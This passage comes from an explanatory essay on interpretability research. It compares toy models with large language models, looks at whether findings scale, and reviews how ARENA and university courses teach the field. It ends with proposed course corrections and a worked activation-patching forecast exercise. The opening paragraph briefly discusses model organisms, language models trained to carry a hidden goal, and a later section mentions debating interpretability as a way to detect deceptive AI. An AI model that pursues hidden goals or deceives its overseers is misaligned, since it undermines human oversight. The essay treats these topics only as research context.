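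The pragmatists are equally wary of model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal. They are a kind of toy model, with a known answer planted in a realistic network. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model is a valid test only if it also keeps its general abilities, since a damaged model is poor evidence about capable ones. Several well-known studies reported how often the planted behaviour appeared but not whether the models kept their general chat ability.

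On the other side, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that future models will differ from today's, so researchers need to know why a technique works to know when it will stop working. It comes from a team that trains language models with most of their connections removed. About half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour in these models, while a behaviour of roughly the same complexity in an ordinary model took over two dozen whole attention heads. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls this approach "a very ambitious bet" and says it is a long way from explaining the company's most powerful models.

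One critic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a partial explanation can be wrong because it misses hidden structure. The critic added that if ambitious researchers settle for partial explanations, it's unclear how they differ from pragmatic ones. Another reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* wanted the field to return to one-layer models and fully understand them before moving to two-layer models. The trouble with skip-trigrams suggests that fully understanding even one-layer models would take a while.

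The warmest defence of toy models is *The pea, the mouse and the LLM*, an unsigned essay that LessWrong's automated filter rejected. It compares small networks to Mendel's peas and to laboratory mice. Judah Folkman, whose drugs cured cancer in mice, reportedly said of the result that he could probably help you if you were a mouse. The essay argues for the same modesty about small networks, and presents them as a place to learn what understanding looks like before asking which principles hold at scale.

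This is a good reason to study toy models, and the Fourier features show that doing so can be useful. But medicine has an established process for taking drugs from mice to clinical trials, where many that worked in mice fail. Interpretability has no comparable process, so a toy result can shape expectations for years before anyone tests it on a large model. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field, and neither rules out such tests.

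### How large the tested models are

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), an early test of circuit analysis on a large model, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and other standard tools still worked, and the researchers used them to find a small set of important heads and MLPs. Their explanation of how some of those heads recognise the right letter was only partly successful, and it worked even less well when they replaced the usual letters with random labels.

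Few tests of toy-based expectations have used large models, and most of the detailed causal work is on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The tests on larger models in the table are weaker or narrower. The superposition result at 70 billion parameters concerns only token directions, and the GPT-4 result concerns only behaviour. Researchers did apply SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they were Anthropic's own staff.

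Outsiders mostly can't, because they need a model's activations, and companies that offer a model only through an interface don't provide them.

The open models that researchers use are also a convenience sample, in which GPT-2, Pythia and a few Llama models recur. Trott points out that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. Size may not be the most important difference between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that intervening on the single most influential attention head changed 43–63% of answers in models with standard attention, but only 20% in models whose heads share keys and values, a more efficient design that newer models increasingly use.

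## What interpretability courses teach and how to correct it

Many newcomers learn interpretability from ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a free online curriculum that also runs as a bootcamp. Its exercises include modular addition, Othello-GPT and the superposition autoencoders. Learners can therefore pick up the same expectations researchers had, perhaps without reading the papers that later tested them.

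### What learners meet

Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, listed the 12 sets of exercises in ARENA's interpretability chapter in August 2026. Four of them are about toy tasks:

| Subject | Exercise sets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Toy tasks | Balanced brackets; grokking and modular arithmetic; Othello-GPT; superposition and SAEs | 4 |
| Language models | Linear probes; function vectors and steering; SAEs; activation oracles; indirect object identification; SAE circuits | 6 |
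| Groundwork | Building a transformer; introduction to mechanistic interpretability | 2 |

ARENA's introduction is hard to classify because learners spend it on induction heads and how attention heads compose, which researchers first worked out in two-layer attention-only models. ARENA also offers monthly problems on small networks trained on algorithmic tasks.

The share of sets on toy models has fallen because the chapter has grown. In February 2026, *New ARENA material* announced sets on linear probes and on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. ARENA also split a long set on SAEs in two. Without these changes, the chapter would have nine sets, four of them on toy models. A new chapter on alignment science has five more sets, all about language models.

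Bootcamp participants get only a week for interpretability. ARENA's report on its January 2026 edition lists induction heads and superposition among the topics, and its report on the May edition adds activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features affect one another and its answer. Modular addition and Othello appear in neither list. People who study alone may see more toy models or fewer. Kaieda notes that ARENA's code repository describes everything after the first two sets as optional, although that description may be out of date.

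Nanda's advice to newcomers has moved further from toy models. His earlier guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started*, was largely a commentary on tutorials by Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder. By September 2025, he was calling the study of toy models trained on algorithmic tasks a past fad, citing his own grokking work as an example. He thought the field already knew that such models are sometimes interpretable, and doubted that more specific findings would generalise. The seven starter projects he suggested all use language models. One uses models with a planted secret word, so learners still have a known answer to look for.

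University courses vary. A session on grokking at Northeastern University in October 2024 included the modular-addition paper. Another Northeastern course starts, in *Week 1*, with a running language model and the logit lens, which reads the model's best guess after each layer. Tel Aviv University runs its graduate course, *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, like a research group, with weekly papers, role-playing and practical exercises. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, expects learners in its course to know at least one finding about a frontier model, such as evidence that it plans ahead.

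Replacing toy models with the latest research is also risky, because the limits of methods under active research are often still unknown. *How ARENA course material gets made* says that interpretability exercises should cover active areas of research, and gives this as a reason for leaving out causal tracing, an influential method that fewer people were still developing. But a course that adopted SAEs in 2024 for this reason would have taught them before most of the disappointing results came out.

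### What the surveys measure

ARENA surveys participants before the bootcamp and on the last day. In the January 2026 edition, 29 participants rated their confidence in identifying circuits at an average of 4.2 out of 10 beforehand and 8.7 afterwards. In the May edition, the average for 26 participants rose from 4.3 to 7.9.

Participants' skills probably did improve, but their self-ratings would also rise if neat exercises had made them overconfident. ARENA asked participants how accurately they had judged their knowledge at the start. In the May edition, most thought they had been about right, and two thought they had overestimated themselves. These answers don't show whether participants' expectations about models turn out to be correct.

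The reports have more on careers. At the end of the May edition, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety to go to, all offered before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one was going into a neighbouring field. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a 2025 survey of 123 former fellows of MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, about their jobs, funding and publications, and warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond.

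None of this measures how a course affects judgement, although ARENA once had a related goal. Its report on the second edition listed helping participants form their own views about research agendas as one of three aims. The four success criteria for the 2026 editions cover recruitment, skills, community and careers.

### Why toys suit beginners

Beginners make many mistakes, and on toy models those mistakes waste little time or computing power. Kaieda could run the superposition exercises on an ordinary processor, but warned that people with little memory might have to skip the sections on larger models such as Gemma, or rent a GPU. Most of Kaieda's difficulties were with keeping track of array dimensions, and there is little reason to pay for a large model while learning that. Nanda similarly advises newcomers to start with skills that give feedback within minutes or hours, and to leave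 those with slower feedback, such as choosing a good research question, for later.

Exercises with known answers also help students. ARENA's bracket exercise uses a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A person can check this by keeping a count that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. In a balanced string, the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. The count for )(()() ends at zero but falls below it at the first bracket, while the count for (()(() never falls below zero but ends at 2.

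arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, an unofficial course built on ARENA, explains how learners can compare this rule with the network. They measure how much each attention head pushes the answer towards "unbalanced" on 3,604 strings. One head in the last layer mostly responds when the count doesn't end at zero, and the other mostly responds to brackets in the wrong order. Learners who have guessed a head's role wrongly will see the mistake as soon as they plot the results, whereas with a language model they might never find out.

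Other exercises remove the guesswork. Transformer Circuits asks learners to write the weights of attention heads by hand to carry out a given algorithm, which is difficult with only a vague idea of how attention works. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* instead gives learners a trained network to reverse-engineer. In one puzzle, the network counts how many different symbols appear in a list of ten. There are 10 billion possible lists, and a line of code gives the right answer for any of them.

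### How toys mislead beginners

The same qualities can give beginners the wrong idea of what interpretability is usually like. Toy models work well in courses partly because researchers chose tasks that were easy to interpret. In a self-review that appears with *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, Nanda says he is proud of his grokking paper, but that interpretability was unusually easy there and people often overrate the work.

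The Northeastern session on grokking shows how a learner can generalize such a result too far. Besides modular addition, it covered small transformers that learned to close brackets, turn statements into questions and put verbs in the right tense. Sri Harsha and Nikhil, the students who wrote up the session, called the modular-addition paper's argument "air tight" more than a year after other researchers described the Pizza algorithm. Sri Harsha concluded that the session's two papers had found the same phenomenon and that the only major difference was the task.

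Yet the write-up also records that the total size of the weights fell in the addition network as the general method formed. In the grammar networks, the weights grew, and their size did not predict which networks would generalise. One write-up is weak evidence about students in general, but extending a result from one network to another is the sort of step that failed when researchers applied findings about grokking in small networks to pretraining.

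Courses can also present an open question as settled. arena-in-12-weeks explains modular addition with the Clock's angle formulas and doesn't mention the Pizza in that lesson. It does warn learners that a formula can give the right sums without being the one the network uses.

Another risk is that the most memorable part of a toy model may be the part least likely to transfer to large models. Kaieda recommends the superposition exercises because learners can watch the features settle into the famous pentagon. But the pentagon, which may be all that a learner remembers, belongs to the half of Elhage and colleagues' forecast that has held up less well.

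The exercises also work too reliably. *New ARENA material* lists this as an advantage, because all the notebooks are tested and learners don't waste time on broken code. That is a good reason to use a course, but a learner who has completed a dozen notebooks has seen a dozen analyses succeed, and research on language models succeeds far less often. Kaieda began to run experiments outside the exercises, and announced an article about an SAE that had a reconstruction error of 0.0000 but latents that weren't necessarily readable. Conjecture's researchers had warned about this in 2022.

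### Corrections

The simplest correction is to follow each toy with a test of the same idea in a language model. Nanda has criticised research proposals that lack this step, but the pairings below are inferences from the earlier cases and don't come from a course:

| Toy exercise | Expectation it encourages | Test in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in two layers | They do most few-shot learning | Ablate them in a Pythia model with over a billion parameters, then ablate function-vector heads |
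| Modular addition | Models add months by rotating around a circle | Patch a month question into an ordinary sum |
| Grokking | New abilities appear long after memorisation | Compare grammar scores on familiar and unfamiliar phrases during training |
| Othello-GPT | Good predictions imply a coherent world model | Describe one seating plan in two ways and compare the answers |
| Superposition | Features form pentagons | Look at how the months are arranged |
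| SAEs on planted features | SAEs find a model's true features | Score a trained SAE against a partly random one |

Most of these tests require few resources by research standards. The seating test needs only prompts, and the grammar test works on a very small language model.

A pairing will teach more if learners write down a prediction first. Nanda advises researchers to keep track of which results came before a claim and which came after. The cases suggest adding a probability to each prediction. A learner who was 55% sure of something false needs a smaller correction than one who was 95% sure, but without a written number, both may later remember having had doubts.

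Courses should teach failures as well as successes. In one of ARENA's new exercises, learners explain why a steering experiment failed. In MAIA's course, students make the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. Neither covers a toy result that failed to transfer to large models, so this part of the proposal is an inference from related examples.

For every toy model, arena-in-12-weeks has learners record the proposed mechanism, the measurement that supports it, an intervention that could test it and the limits of the evidence. Any course could easily add this. The arena-in-12-weeks lesson on modular addition also includes a control. Learners keep only the network's key frequencies, then remove them, then keep only a random set of the same size. If the random set did nearly as well, the key frequencies would be much less interesting.

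Courses should include some exercises with no clean answer, though no source here proposes this. ARC has published a 432-parameter network that it failed to explain fully. An instructor could ask learners to spend a day on it and then describe exactly what they don't understand, without telling them in advance that experts got stuck too. This would also help them learn when to stop, which they can't learn from toy models with known answers.

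Learners could then change a toy's assumptions until its main result breaks. This is another inference, based on changes that researchers have already made:

- In modular addition, enlarge the training set until the delay before generalisation disappears.
- In the superposition autoencoder, replace the independent features with words that occur together, and see whether the neat shapes survive.
- In the planted-feature test, add more features per dimension until some SAE designs fail.

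Each change takes little code and helps learners see that a toy result depends on particular conditions. They can then ask whether a language model meets those conditions. Nanda has suggested using Othello-GPT to study transformers because it is simple enough to be tractable but still has many unsolved questions. It would suit this kind of exercise once learners have finished the smaller networks.

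Barez and colleagues released notebooks that reproduce important findings so that readers can build intuition by experimenting. An instructor could adapt these, or ARENA's, by asking students to predict each result before running the cell that prints it.

### A worked exercise: six months after August

This exercise is for learners who have already analysed modular addition and know the Clock and Pizza algorithms. They forecast how Llama-3.1-8B gets from "six months after August" to February. They must write down their forecasts before searching for the answer or asking an AI model, which may have been trained on the relevant paper.

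Learners list every rival mechanism they can think of and estimate how likely each one is. Nanda tells newcomers to assign most of their probability to explanations they haven't thought of yet. That may be too much for a question this narrow, but the list should include "something else".

The learners will take activations from the month question at its last token and patch them into an ordinary sum, 20 + 31. With this sum, an answer of 51 can only mean that the patch did nothing. August is month 8, so if the sum were 3 + 5, an answer of 8 could mean either that the patch had inserted the starting month or that it had done nothing.

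The month question also has to count past December. "Two months after March" doesn't test whether the calculation wraps around at 12, because 3 + 2 = 5 either way.

If learners patch the whole vector after the last layer, the model will answer "February" whichever mechanism is right, because that vector fully determines the next token. Patching the whole vector in a middle layer is better, but it also brings in the information that the question is about months. The published experiment patched only the few directions that carry the answer. An instructor can supply these directions, since finding them would take up most of the session.

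**Stating what each rival mechanism predicts.** The table shows one learner's forecast, with invented numbers. The third column gives the learner's belief in each mechanism. The fourth gives the chance that, if that mechanism were the right one, the model's most common type of answer over 50 month questions would be the base-10 total, such as 14.

| Mechanism | Answer to 20 + 31 after patching | Belief before | Chance of totals | Belief after seeing totals |
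|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation around 12 months | Not 14, since 2 and 14 are the same point | 60% | 5% | 23% |
| Base-10 addition, then conversion | 14 | 10% | 70% | 54% |
| Addition that wraps at 12 | 2 | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| A stored fact | "February", or still 51 | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| Something else | Anything | 10% | 20% | 15% |

To get an overall forecast, the learner multiplies each belief by the chance beside it and adds the results:

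0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.13.

So this learner gives a 13% chance that totals will be the most common answer. The last column follows from the same numbers. Base-10 addition contributes 0.07 of the 0.13, so if that happens, the learner should give it a probability of 0.07 / 0.13, or 54%. Belief in rotation drops from 60% to 23%. If the last two columns of beliefs were nearly the same, the test would not be worth running.

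**Learners run the controls first.** They check that the model answers both questions correctly without patching. They then patch in the plain sum 8 + 6, which should produce 14 however the model handles months. If it doesn't, they can't conclude anything from a failure on the month questions. They also patch the same number of random directions, which should leave the answer at 51. Before seeing the results, they agree on how to count near misses such as 114, because it's tempting to be generous afterward.

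Courses can score the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Since the model does produce totals, the learner who said 13% scores (1 − 0.13)² = 0.76, while someone who said 50% scores 0.25 and someone who said 80% scores 0.04.

A single score mostly reflects luck, so learners repeat the exercise. They could next forecast the answers to questions about hours, then weekdays. The weekday results are messier, so they also give learners practice with a case that has no clean answer.

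Learners who expected rotation should say which feature of the toy network led them to expect it. A reasonable answer is that the toy network learned only one task, while the language model already had a way to add. They can test this explanation by training a small network on both ordinary sums and month questions, using the same number tokens for both, and repeating the patch. The instructor doesn't need to know the result in advance. If the small network still rotates, having another way to add is not enough to explain what Llama does.

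### How to test whether the corrections work

These corrections are plausible, but so was the idea that toy models would teach people what to expect of large models. A course could test the corrections by randomly dividing learners into two groups that do the same toy exercises. One group would then spend its remaining time on the corrections, while the other would spend the same amount of time on more toy models. Afterwards, both groups would predict whether a set of toy results transfers to language models.

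The questions must be new to the learners. Published results are risky because some will have read them and others will remember a summary. An instructor could instead run known tests on new tasks or new models and keep the results private until the learners have submitted their forecasts.

The set should contain both successes and failures. Suppose only 20% of the results transfer. A learner who says 20% every time will get an average Brier score of

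0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16,

which looks much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, although this learner can't tell one result from another. A course that taught only failed transfers could produce exactly this kind of blanket pessimism. The study should therefore also compare each learner's average forecast for results that transferred with their average for results that didn't. Better judgement would widen that gap.

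One bootcamp is too small for this. With 13 people in each group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, and few changes to a course have effects that large. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 people per group, or roughly five ARENA cohorts. The groups would also talk to each other, as ARENA's participants said they learned most about the wider field over shared meals.

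Online learners would be easier to recruit and keep apart. ARENA received 571 applications for its May 2026 edition and had room for fewer than 30 people, so it could invite the applicants it turned down to take part while they study the free material.

A course is meant to improve the research its students go on to do, and forecasts measure that only indirectly. The projects in the final week of ARENA's bootcamp offer a more direct measure. Someone who doesn't know which group a participant was in could read each proposal that relies on a toy model and record whether it includes a test in a language model and whether it specifies what result would count as failure. Repeating the forecasts after six months would show whether any improvement lasts.
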